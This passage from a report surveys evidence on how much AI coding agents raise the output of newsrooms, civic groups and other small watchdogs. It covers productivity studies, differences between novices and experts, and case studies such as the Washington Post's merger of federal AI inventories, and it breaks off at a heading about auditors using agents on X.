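With all types of AI tool combined, programmers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code but edited only 3.9 times as many files. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The researchers attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the human work between stages, such as reviewing changes, combining them and deciding when the software is ready.

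The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose in three of four large app marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. These apps may have been worse, or people may have needed more time to discover them.

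Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that carry out a task alone, because such agents can't release software themselves. The 30 percent figure for releases therefore covers only code completion and agents that a programmer supervises. More independent agents could still lead to more releases indirectly, by leaving people more time for the final stages.

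For a watchdog, the equivalent of a release is a finished investigation. Suppose a group used to analyse ten datasets and publish ten investigations a year. If its gains shrank in the same way, it would now analyse 28 datasets and publish 13 investigations. That is a real improvement, but the staff would probably greatly overestimate how much more productive they had become. A funder that counted datasets or lines of code would also overestimate the gain.

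The loss could be larger in an investigation than in software, because a company can release a program with minor faults and fix it the following week, whereas a newsroom may be sued over one false accusation. But the people in the GitHub sample could already program. In a group that has been unable to analyse its data at all, programming may be the stage that delays all the other work, and more of the gain would then carry through to publication.

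The stage at which a watchdog uses an agent also matters. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, the same improvement adds more to final output when it comes late in the process, because fewer human stages remain to reduce its effect. A modest time saving in assembling the evidence for a lawyer might therefore produce more publications than a huge time saving in downloading records.

### What is known outside software

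Social scientists' work resembles data journalism, since they collect records, analyse them and have to defend the result. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. One in five used a coding agent at least weekly. Compared with others in the same discipline and career stage, these weekly users had started about 10 percent more empirical projects in the previous six months and posted about 75 percent more working papers (drafts that have not yet passed a journal's review), but they had not submitted more papers to journals.

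As with software, the advantage faded towards the end of the process, though six months may be too short for a new project to reach a journal. The survey can't show that agents caused the advantage, because productive researchers may have been the first to adopt them. Anthropic sells the most common agent in the sample and recruited respondents by offering access to it. The company is also running a randomized experiment in which some researchers receive Claude Code, but has not reported the results.

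No one appears to have published a comparable trial of how much time coding agents save newsroom staff. Surveys of journalists mostly record whether they use AI. In one by Cision, a public relations software company, about a fifth of nearly 1,900 journalists said they did not use AI, down from a third a year earlier (reported in Abramo 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). In interviews for *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dutch journalists said they were surprised by how quickly AI could summarize large amounts of material, but similar impressions misled the programmers in METR's first trial. A registered experiment, *AI in the Newsroom*, measures how readers respond to AI-generated journalism, not how long the work takes.

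Some research suggests that newsrooms lose part of the time AI saves them. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 election, cites several earlier studies in which journalists took on new work monitoring AI systems and checking the quality of their output. CNTI calls for research that compares investigative reporting with other kinds of journalism.

Evidence from civil society and public bodies is also indirect. The CIVICUS survey recorded which groups used AI and what kept the others from using it, but not how many hours it saved. He et al. cite a study of public-sector programmers that found no significant change in productivity with GitHub Copilot, which began as a code completion tool.

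Results from software firms are therefore a reasonable guide only to the technical part of a watchdog's work. In the earlier example, technical steps took 40 percent of the watchdog's time. If agents made those steps 1.46 times as fast, the main estimate of He and colleagues, the group would complete 14 percent more projects a year. If agents made them three times as fast, the median speed gain in METR's survey, it would complete 36 percent more. Even a thirteenfold time saving on those steps, the top of METR's range, would increase the number of projects by only 59 percent.

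## Who gains more, novices or experts

Coding agents help some people much more than others, which average gains don't show. Small watchdogs are unusual because their staff often have deep domain expertise, meaning knowledge of a task's subject as distinct from programming skill, but program little or not at all. A reporter who has covered hospital finances for fifteen years, for example, may never have opened a command line. That reporter could gain a great deal if the benefits of coding agents depend on domain expertise. If they depend on programming skill instead, most of the gain will go to organizations that already employ programmers, including AI developers.

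### Earlier tools helped beginners most

Studies of chat and code-completion tools up to 2025 mostly found that the least experienced workers gained the most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers who got access to an AI chat assistant at different times. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became both faster and better, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. An earlier version (2023) put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34 percent. It suggested that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, from which beginners had the most to learn. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI help can disrupt the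 work of top performers.

Programmers showed a similar pattern with GitHub Copilot when it was mainly a code completion tool. Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* describes trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, where access to Copilot raised the number of tasks completed per week by 26 percent on average. Recent hires and junior programmers gained 27 to 39 percent, while senior programmers gained 8 to 13 percent. Junior staff also used the tool more, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers couldn't see the code, so they don't know how good the extra work was.

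Users of those tools could check each suggestion as it came. With a coding agent, they have to describe the job well at the start and judge a large piece of work at the end, and beginners find both difficult. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) cites an economic model by Ide and Talamàs, which predicts that assistive AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

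### Success rates in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of agents and expertise. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model rated the user's expertise in each transcript on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based its ratings on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other.

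The rating applies to the task, not to the person's job or general ability. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never written Python code counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and then notice the month-end case that the script gets wrong.

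Other classifiers judged how each session ended. A session was a "verified success" if the user appeared to have achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the task. A looser measure also counted partial successes and required no such evidence. For fairness, Anthropic compared sessions that had the same type of work, subject, month and broad occupational group of user, and a similar estimated value.

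| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

"Trouble" here means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing any code. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a reporter who is new to a subject may need only a working grasp of it to get most of the benefit.

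A background in software mattered much less. The model inferred the user's occupation in about 70 percent of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and was instructed not to treat coding itself as a sign that the user was a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. On the looser measure, the figures were 89 and 88 percent. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success. This may be because directing an agent resembles directing staff, or because managers are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

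The way users and Claude divided the decisions helps explain these results. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the job was finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. A subject expert can make many of the planning decisions without knowing how to program.

Suppose a reporter wants a table showing how much a city has paid each building contractor. A reporter familiar with the city's contracts will know that it files amendments separately, so adding up only the original contracts gives too low a total. That reporter can tell the agent to match each amendment to its contract, then check the result against a project whose final cost is public. A novice may ask for the same table, get one without the amendments, and not notice that anything is wrong.

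Experts also got more work out of each instruction, typically about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. A reporter who can give an agent a larger piece of work has more time for interviews, though longer output isn't necessarily better.

### Weaknesses in the session data

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people believe non-programmers can use it well. It has less to gain from reporting that novices do badly, so that part of the result is somewhat more credible.

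The expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript, so they could be correlated even if expertise made no difference. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. A user whose session goes badly may look like a novice because Claude keeps correcting them. The classifiers also accept a user's explicit confirmation as evidence of success, so a session could be rated a verified success because a reporter thanked Claude for a table and asked for no changes.

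Anthropic compared some of the model's classifications with automatic records. The records showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions the model labelled as creating or changing code. This confirms what kind of work took place, but not that the work was correct.

Users also chose to use the tool, so a lawyer who installs Claude Code is probably more comfortable with computers than most lawyers. Many people outside software occupations can program too, especially in finance and the sciences, which are among the largest non-software groups in the data. The 29 percent success rate is therefore probably too optimistic for a reporter who has never written code.

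The expertise scale is similarly ambiguous. The model could rate someone an expert for knowing tax law or for knowing a large body of code, so the gap between novices and experts doesn't show the effect of subject knowledge alone. The case for the expert who can't code combines two averages, one for expertise and one for occupation, and neither is specific to such people.

Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after a session ended, including whether anyone used the code. A watchdog needs its findings to survive challenges from the institutions they concern.

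### Finished work that its author doesn't understand

Two experiments tested what users understood about the work they had produced with an agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closer to a watchdog's data work. Twenty professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees were about to leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure and consider what the resulting model could show.

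Without guidance, the agent built a circular model. It labeled employees as leavers based on certain columns of the data, then used the same columns to predict who would leave. The model appeared to be about 90 percent accurate, but that figure only measured how well it reproduced the agent's own labels. Of the 15 participants whose work included a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

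A watchdog could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it asks an agent to find corrupt contracts in a database that has no record of convictions. The agent might label every contract with a single bidder and a late price rise as corrupt, then report that these two features strongly predict corruption.

Novices in data science finished more of the task than experts. Six of the 12 novices produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But the experts understood their work better, scoring 51 percent on questions about it, compared with 22 percent for novices. Two experts but no novices realized that their model was circular. The experts' analyses were also slightly more valid (59 percent versus 50 percent).

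Expertise helped only people who stayed involved in the work. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, including one who handed the whole job to several sub-agents and ran out of time to review the result. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their final work, but graders did not rate that work higher.

Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The sample was small, and the company had originally given job applicants several days for the task. The relevant expertise was in data science rather than in the subject matter. A reporter who has covered the company might well ask how the agent knew who had left, which is the right question and requires no knowledge of statistics. But the reporter could still miss a less obvious flaw, such as a comparison between groups that differed from the start.

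In the second experiment, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses, and randomly split them into two groups. One group used an agent that edited their code. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

The students who used the agent finished faster and produced more accurate code. Among them, weaker programmers did as well as stronger ones, much as in the earlier studies of completion tools. But the students who used the agent scored much lower on questions about their own code, and the weaker programmers understood their code least.

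Both groups then had to add features to their game using only the chatbot. The students who had used the agent did about as well as the others, because starting with better code roughly made up for the difficulty of extending code they understood less. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the students who had used the agent were worse at adding to it.

The experiment used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and a newsroom that updates an investigation every year could ask a current agent to make the changes. The loss of understanding is a harder problem when a company's lawyers ask how the newsroom calculated a figure. However, the two groups did not clearly differ on questions about how the game would behave if the code changed, so the students with the agent may have understood what their program did better than they understood how it worked. That may often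 be enough for a reporter, although a hidden choice, such as how the program treats missing records, can still change a finding.

Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78 percent on questions testing how well they understood its work, compared with 62 percent for those who let changes through automatically. The first group had also known more about web programming beforehand. Unlike the programmers in METR's first trial, who misjudged how much time AI saved them, these students judged their own understanding fairly accurately. A watchdog may therefore learn something useful by asking staff whether they could explain an analysis.

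### Working outside one's own field

Programmers use agents to work in programming languages they don't know. Quispe and Xu studied 5,346 programmers on GitHub and compared those who started using Claude Code between April and September 2025 with those who started later. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a programmer worked in rose by about 2.5, from an average of 0.9, which is low because it includes months without any public activity. About half of the increase remained a month later, and it continued to fade after that.

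Programmers also took up about 1.2 more new languages than expected in the month they adopted an agent. The usual rate was 0.3 a month. Narrow specialists took up two to three times as many new languages as equally active programmers who already used many. Specialists had more unfamiliar languages to try and the general skill to direct and check the agent's work.

Some of this increase probably came from the projects people chose. A programmer who decides to build an app in Rust may install Claude Code to do it, and the data would then show a new language and a new tool in the same month. The study also measures which languages people published code in, not which ones they learned. Everyone in it could already program, so it provides little evidence about a reporter who can't.

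People who move into an entirely different kind of work face a harder problem. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at a large British company, using its own generative AI tool rather than a coding agent. The researchers, from Harvard Business School and Stanford, asked 78 employees of IG, a financial trading firm, to outline and then write an article about investing for its website. Only the 12 web analysts normally did this work. The other participants were 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as programmers and data scientists. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the average grades, out of five, for work done with AI:

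| Group | Outline | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, everyone could produce a good outline, but the technology specialists' articles were about 13 percent worse than the web analysts'. AI still cut the average time to write an article from 87 minutes to 22.

The technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the specialists made articles too short for search engines and removed calls to action because they didn't see the point of them. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. Bojinov helped run the study, and both authors argue that these employees were good at using AI but lacked the basic marketing knowledge to judge what it produced.

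The experiment dates from 2024, and today's models might produce a draft that needs less editing. But watchdogs can run into the same problem whether their staff lack subject knowledge or statistical knowledge. A programmer may "correct" an unusual item in a hospital's accounts that a health reporter would recognize as the story. The reporter may ask an agent to remove a statistical adjustment because it makes the results harder to explain.

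AI can also be most useful to people in fields they know little about, at least at the beginning. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), researchers said AI told them little new about their main field but helped them find unfamiliar ideas in a second one, which they could then look up. Publishing a claim, however, also requires checking it. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, quotes a power-sector trainer who warned that outside your own expertise "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

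### Who gains inside a small organization

Subject specialists who can't code, such as a tax reporter or a former auditor working for a campaign group, will probably gain the most in absolute terms. They used to have to wait for a programmer or drop the idea, and can now do much of the data work alone. The main risk is a statistical mistake that subject knowledge doesn't reveal, such as some forms of the circular model. A small group can reduce this risk by having someone with statistical training check the method before the specialist builds a story on it.

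An organization's only programmer, who may have always analysed data in Python, may now be able to build an interactive website or a phone app, much as the specialists on GitHub worked in unfamiliar languages. Colleagues may also bring the programmer fewer routine requests. But the programmer's judgement about the subject doesn't improve, so a subject specialist still has to decide what the data mean.

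Editors and project leaders may do better than their technical background suggests, because their jobs already involve describing work to other people and judging the results. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from the high success rate of managers in Anthropic's data.

Going by the earlier studies, interns, volunteers and new staff who know neither programming nor the subject should gain the most. With an agent, they can produce a complete analysis in an afternoon, but a senior colleague may need longer to find its faults than to redo the work. New staff may gain more by first using an agent to learn the subject, especially if a working grasp of it is enough to get most of the benefit.

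Programmers were scarcer at newsrooms and campaign groups than at AI developers, so these watchdogs benefit more when programming skill matters less. They may also know more about their subject than the institutions they investigate. A welfare rights group, for example, may understand benefit rules better than the company that sold the government its fraud-detection software.

Model evaluators have no such advantage, because their subject is AI and the developers they assess employ far more AI experts. Expertise also doesn't guarantee a large gain. METR's staff know both the subject and the tools, yet they reported the lowest value gains in METR's survey.

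Specialists also keep their advantage only as long as agents need a knowledgeable user. Anthropic suggests that if expertise comes to matter less over time, the reason could be that models have begun to supply the judgement users now bring. That would help newsrooms with no specialist on the subject, but it would also make a watchdog's own knowledge less valuable relative to money for running more agents.

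## Journalists and civic groups working with public records

US federal agencies each have to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. In early 2026, *The Washington Post* used a coding agent to help combine more than two dozen of these inventories into one analysis. The government later released its own combined count, so readers can compare the *Post*'s agent-assisted analysis with an official version of the same data.

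### The Washington Post's analysis of government AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office urged every part of the government to use AI, and the Post's reporters wanted to know what agencies had done since. The inventories were the obvious source, but they are hard to combine. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies publish them in different forms and leave the category blank for many entries. Some also don't keep the identification numbers needed to follow a system from year to year.

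Observatorio Global UDLAP, a news digest from a Mexican university, credits the story to Kevin Schaul and three other reporters. By his own account, Schaul first asked the agent to do everything at once, which failed, and he also hit his subscription's usage limit. He made progress by dividing up the job. He cleaned a list by hand for the agent to work from, and the agent wrote a script (a short program) that merged the mismatched spreadsheets. Schaul then read the code himself.

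Because the agent wrote a script instead of copying the data, Schaul could check the rules for merging the spreadsheets without checking every row. For example, one agency's spreadsheet might have a column called "status" where another's has "stage of development". The script needs an explicit line that treats the two as the same, and anyone who can read code can see whether that line is right. The newsroom can also rerun the script whenever another agency posts its inventory.

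The finished story, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*, reported 2,987 active uses of AI at 29 agencies at the end of 2025, up from 1,684 a year earlier. Agencies had marked hundreds as "high impact", meaning that AI is the main basis for a significant decision or affects people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed the most, with 174. The reporters also found at least 180 chatbots and 151 entries related to immigration or the border. One of these was a system from the contractor Palantir that extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants for deportation officers.

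Much of the story had to come from sources other than a merged table. A Veterans Affairs spokesperson told the reporters that the department had not yet tested or deployed four of the systems they asked about, including one meant to identify patients at risk of suicide. The Pentagon doesn't have to publish an inventory, so the reporters relied on a memo from the defense secretary and a request to contractors. Other gaps remained. The entry for one FBI tool describes its output only as "text", and the inventories don't show how much anyone uses the tools they list.

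The story appeared on February 9, twelve days after the agencies' deadline, so the reporters had little time to merge the last inventories and report on them. The dates don't show how long the same work would have taken without an agent.

### How the Post's count compares with the official one

The budget office published its combined inventory on April 14, about nine weeks after the Post's story, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Three reports give different figures for the growth in government AI.

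| Source | Agencies | Uses in 2024 | Uses in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post's own merger | 29 | 1,684 | 2,987 | 77% |
| Official inventory, as reported by Global Government Forum | 56 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Official inventory, as reported by FedScoop | roughly 40 | not given | about 3,600 | nearly 70% |

The two reports on the official inventory agree on the 2025 total, so they must have used different totals for 2024. A rise of nearly 70 percent to 3,600 implies about 2,100 uses in 2024, well above 1,757. An agent could calculate either percentage in seconds, but a reporter has to decide which 2024 total makes the fairer comparison.

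The Post's word "active" is also ambiguous. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses in the official inventory, so the Post's count of 2,987 almost certainly included many systems still in development.

NASA reported the largest jump of any agency, from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much and that the new total included research projects it had previously left out. The text of the Post's story doesn't mention NASA. A merged table makes such a jump easy to see, but a reporter still has to ask the agency why it happened or know how the reporting rules have changed. Even without NASA, the government would have added about 1,000 uses, so the finding of rapid growth still stands, though some of the remaining growth may also come from fuller reporting.

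Publishing early also made it easier to track later changes. By April, agencies had to make their high-impact systems meet minimum risk-management rules or stop using them. Several agencies changed their inventories around that deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from certain systems. Anyone who had kept the February files and a working script could list which labels had been removed.

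The Post is a large newspaper that could assign the story to four reporters, at least one of whom knew how to read code. Most of the other documented cases involve smaller groups or single reporters, and few of them ended in a published investigation.

### Three weeks of work redone in two days

In 2012, the Italian data journalist Jacopo Ottaviani spent about three weeks turning a spreadsheet of 915 deaths in Italian prisons into an online map, which ran on the *Guardian*'s data blog. In *From weeks of work to days*, Ottaviani (2026) describes rebuilding it with AI in two days.

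He used Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that applies the same kind of agent to general office work, and wrote none of the code by hand. He split the job into about twenty tasks, such as cleaning the data, drawing the base map and adding filters. For each one he described what he wanted, checked the result and asked for corrections, usually over five or six rounds. That comes to at least 100 exchanges in two days. Like Schaul, he advises against asking for everything at once, because the model then produces code too tangled to debug. Unlike the 2012 map, the new version has filters, data on overcrowding and text in two languages.

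The numbers on the map's groups of nearby markers also didn't add up, and a chart showed incorrect yearly totals for deaths and suicides. Ottaviani noticed because he compared the figures with the source. After he asked the model to check again, it found the fault and fixed it in one step.

If three weeks means fifteen working days, Ottaviani worked about seven times as fast as in 2012. Several things besides the agent could have contributed:

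- He had already done the project once and knew the records well.
- A prison newspaper had collected the data for him.
- Free mapping software had improved in the meantime.
- He has a degree in computer science and told the model which mapping library to use, which he says saved a lot of correction.

The two versions may not have reached the same standard either. Ottaviani calls the new one a working prototype that may contain errors. He plans to have another agent check its data against the original records one by one. He takes this idea partly from Jaemark Tordecilla, whose Philippine survey dashboard is related to the work in the Reuters Institute's *I vibe coded a complex data visualisation and analysis dashboard*. The map made in two days is usable, but a newsroom may not be able to defend it until someone does that check.

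His second project, a portal on road accidents in Rome, needed less direction. Ottaviani asked Fable 5, a newer and more capable Anthropic model, for a simple ranking of dangerous junctions. The model instead proposed weighting crashes by deaths and injuries, so that a junction with many minor collisions would not rank above one where people regularly die. Ottaviani checked a sample of the results against the city's data before trusting them.

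The weighting makes sense, but it is an editorial choice. The number of injuries treated as equal to one death can determine which junction ranks first, and a city official who disputes the ranking may ask who chose that number. The portal is a prototype, and its data end in 2022 because the city has released nothing newer. Ottaviani hopes the portal will encourage the city to publish more.

### Collecting records from hundreds of websites

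Both Schaul and Ottaviani started with records that someone else had compiled. When no such collection exists, reporters often have to build one by scraping many websites, each with its own layout. Writing one scraper is routine for a journalist who can program, but writing a hundred can take too long to be worthwhile.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Scraper Factories* (2026) describes a tool that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University built to create web scrapers. A user enters a list of web addresses. The tool sends the relevant parts of each page to a language model, which writes a program to collect items such as press releases or school board minutes. Unlike a coding agent, the tool writes only this kind of program. In the center's tests, more than three-quarters of the scrapers worked without human help, and each cost an average of $0.08 to create. At that rate,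 a hundred scrapers would cost about $8, and up to 25 would need repairs.

In autumn 2025, journalism students used the tool to build scrapers for more than 100 universities, many of them under federal investigation. The $8 doesn't include the students' work testing the programs and checking the code for mistakes, which made up most of the cost. By late May 2026, the scrapers were adding the universities' public announcements every day to a database that the center had not yet published.

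The finished scrapers run without AI, so the daily cost stays low and the rules for collecting data change only when somebody edits the code. A scraper can still break when a university redesigns its website. The tool then alerts the staff, and someone has to fix it.

### Teaching reporters to use agents

In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison taught a three-hour workshop on coding agents at NICAR, an annual conference for data journalists. Participants explored and cleaned data with the programming language Python and the database software SQLite. *Coding agents for data analysis* (Willison, 2026) reports that they used $23 of Codex tokens in total, through an account with a spending limit that Willison provided.

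Token costs are therefore not a major obstacle to learning how to use an agent. Regular use can cost far more, as it did at the software company that doubled its number of code changes.

In one of the workshop's demonstrations, Claude Code built a web page that draws a heat map of San Francisco's trees. The default query targets roughly 200,000 trees, but the page's status line shows that it had loaded and plotted only 1,000. A reporter who looked at the colours and missed the status line could easily mistake the small sample for the whole city.

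Developers market coding agents mainly to programmers, as Willison notes, but interest among journalists is strong. Wilson's *Work smarter, dig deeper* describes a packed session on vibe coding, which means creating software by describing it in plain language, at the same conference. Investigative Reporters and Editors, the association that runs the conference, has a Claude Code subscription.

*I onboarded a team of journalists to Claude Cowork* describes a one-hour workshop at Arizona State University's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism. Its author, the center's professor of AI and investigative journalism, taught seven colleagues to use the agent. Setup took most of them over half an hour. One couldn't open the browser the agent needed, and another's agent kept trying to use the wrong one. By the end, everyone had completed a simple scraping exercise.

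A few weeks later, the professor interviewed five of the seven. The professor uses Cowork every day, but only one colleague had clearly made it part of her regular work. She was scraping tax data with it and had used it to find state spending figures while on the phone. The center's executive editor had used it to recover a corrupted document he had spent hours on. Another colleague had asked it to look for story ideas in dozens of public records, but she found the results unimpressive and had not logged in again. Several people appeared not to have used it since the workshop.

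Even a successful first session doesn't guarantee lasting use. The obstacles included faulty software and bad experiences with earlier AI tools, and one colleague worried about becoming "dead weight" by failing to learn. When he and the professor tried the agent on a task that another AI tool had failed to do, the agent failed too. Since the gains at the company that He and colleagues studied went mainly to heavy users, a small newsroom may get more from one or two people who use an agent constantly than from a short course for everyone.

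### A test on the tax filings of 20 nonprofits

The same professor compared Claude Cowork with OpenAI's Codex by giving them identical instructions for a typical reporting task. Each agent had to find the tax filings of Arizona's 20 largest nonprofits, calculate how much of each group's revenue went to executives' pay and how much to its programs, write a tip sheet, and link to every source.

Each agent produced a spreadsheet within minutes, which the professor estimated would have taken hours by hand. Both agents also warned that reported executive pay of $0 wasn't necessarily a good sign, since a nonprofit's leaders may, for instance, be paid by a related organization. Without that warning, a reporter might have praised a group for frugality when its leaders were well paid.

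The most important difference was that Claude's spreadsheet linked each nonprofit to its own filing on ProPublica's website, while Codex's links led to a file with tens of thousands of rows of tax data. A reporter could open Claude's link and compare the figures directly, but would have to search Codex's file for the right row. The Howard Center preferred Claude's result for this reason, and because its layout was clearer and its leads were more interesting.

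Each agent attempted one task once, so a second attempt might have turned out differently. The professor also doesn't report comparing the extracted figures with the filings. The test shows that both agents could quickly produce a promising first draft, but it gives no error rate. It also doesn't describe a published story, only a tip sheet suggesting where a reporter might look next.

### Civic groups with few staff

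Open Knowledge Brasil, a civic group that makes government data easier to use, has shrunk from 15 staff to eight, all part-time. Its main project, according to Schneier and Sanders, is Querido Diário ("Dear Diary"), which collects the official gazettes in which Brazilian municipalities publish laws and decisions. It covers 469 municipalities with about a third of the country's population.

Reporters have used the collection in investigations. After floods killed at least 160 people in the state of Rio Grande do Sul in 2024, *The Intercept*'s Brazilian newsroom used the gazettes to show that a contractor maintaining the flood defences had hired the chief inspector who used to assess its work. An official investigation later attributed the flood to natural causes but also found failures in the floodgates, pumps and dikes.

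That investigation didn't involve a coding agent, and the platform dates from 2021. The group's director, Haydée Svab, sees AI coding tools mainly as a way to keep the project running. The tools allow fewer and less specialized programmers to maintain complex software, but Schneier and Sanders don't name an agent or measure how much work the tools save. They expect that AI won't replace lost funding.

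The Tow Center's figures give a rough idea of what expanding Querido Diário might involve. Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, and the project does not cover about 5,000 of them. At $0.08 each, first drafts of scrapers for all of these would cost about $400. If a quarter failed, the staff and volunteers would have to repair about 1,250 scrapers and then keep all 5,000 working. More could fail, because gazettes are often PDFs in varied formats and some municipalities may not put theirs online.

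Civic groups often struggle to maintain their software. Open Knowledge Brasil also took over Operação Serenata de Amor, a project that used machine learning to find suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. Its code has had no substantial update in about six years. The company hosting Ottaviani's first prison map took it offline. An agent could make it cheaper to repair old software or move it to a new host, but somebody still has to notice the problem and take responsibility for the project.

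Earth Genome, a nonprofit that uses satellite data to monitor the environment, used coding agents for office work. Maron (2026) describes in *devlog* replacing an awkward staffing spreadsheet with a small web application in a few hours, using Claude and then the code editor Cursor. The application shows which staff have too much work and where the group needs more help. Later that week, he built another to track grant proposals.

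Maron has some programming experience and stepped in when the agent got stuck. At one point it wrote elaborate code to display the group's logo on the login page, when putting the image in the right folder was enough. He wouldn't use software this rough in a full public release, but he thought it was good enough for colleagues.

These tools add to oversight capacity only indirectly, by leaving staff more time for monitoring. Maron writes that without AI the group would not have built the grant tracker at all, so the time saved isn't simply the time it would have taken to build by hand. He also found it hard to stop adding features. Work on an internal tool can easily become what METR calls a Cadillac task if staff keep improving the tool after it meets their needs.

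Many people outside established groups are now building civic software too. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a large catalogue of such projects, found a clear trend towards vibe-coded apps in early 2026, according to National Civic Review's *Curating the Curators* (2026). One-third of the legislation trackers it had found in ten years had appeared in the last 15 months of that period. That is about three and a half times the earlier average monthly rate, although the curators may also have become better at finding projects.

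It is too early to know how many of the new trackers will last or find an audience. Many draw on the same official data about Congress, so several may duplicate one another. Demirer and colleagues found that a surge of new apps did not increase total use.

### Missing comparisons

Most of these accounts were written by people who chose to use an agent. None compares similar groups with and without agents. Few cover abandoned projects, which makes the Howard Center's interviews with people who stopped unusually useful. Several of the writers also teach the use of AI or built the tool they describe, which gives them reason to be enthusiastic.

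A contest at Northwestern University asked for much fuller records. According to the university's *Global AI challenge to transform investigative journalism* (2026), teams had from May to July 2026 to use Claude to look for news in congressional press releases and lobbying disclosures. They had to submit their findings, the reusable instructions and code they had written, and complete logs of their sessions, including where a person stepped in. The judges also considered whether others could apply the method to new data.

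Such logs would let an outsider trace a finding back through the agent's work and count the human corrections. They wouldn't show how long the investigation would have taken by hand. Prizes also attract people already confident with the tools. A newsroom could get better evidence by keeping the same kind of log, including hours worked, for every project it starts.

### Public records about AI developers

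Almost all of these projects examine governments or nonprofits. Even the Post's analysis, which is about AI, focuses more on the agencies that use it than on the companies that build it. One reason is that governments publish so much. The Post could count federal AI systems because the law requires agencies to list them, and Querido Diário depends on gazettes that municipalities have to publish.

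Some methods don't work on private companies, which disclose less. The Howard Center's test would work on METR, a small watchdog, but not on Anthropic, a large for-profit developer whose finances are harder for the public to examine.

Political spending is an exception, because US election law requires disclosure. Transformer, a publication about AI and power, tracks spending by political groups with ties to the AI industry and donations by AI companies' employees. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, a program collects new filings from the Federal Election Commission every six hours, groups different versions of an employer's name under one company, and replaces old filings with amended ones. Transformer doesn't mention using a coding agent to build the tracker, but agents can write this kind of software.

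The hard part is identifying which political groups have ties to the industry, which Transformer does from filings, news reports and companies' own disclosures. The totals would leave out any group it missed, however often the program ran. A reporter who knows campaign finance is more likely to notice the omission, much as knowing a task's subject helped users in Anthropic's session data.

Northwestern's contest data could support similar work, since companies that lobby Congress have to disclose their lobbying. An agent could compare an AI developer's public statements about bills with the bills it reported lobbying on. But these records cover a company's money and political activity, and contain little about how its models behave.

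## Auditors testing algorithms and AI models

AI agents can help auditors test AI models and social media platforms. An agent can act as the test user, for example by scrolling through a feed and reacting to posts, which saves the work of recruiting volunteers. A coding agent can also write the test, including the program that scores the results, which supplies skills that a small group may not have.

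### Agents as users of X

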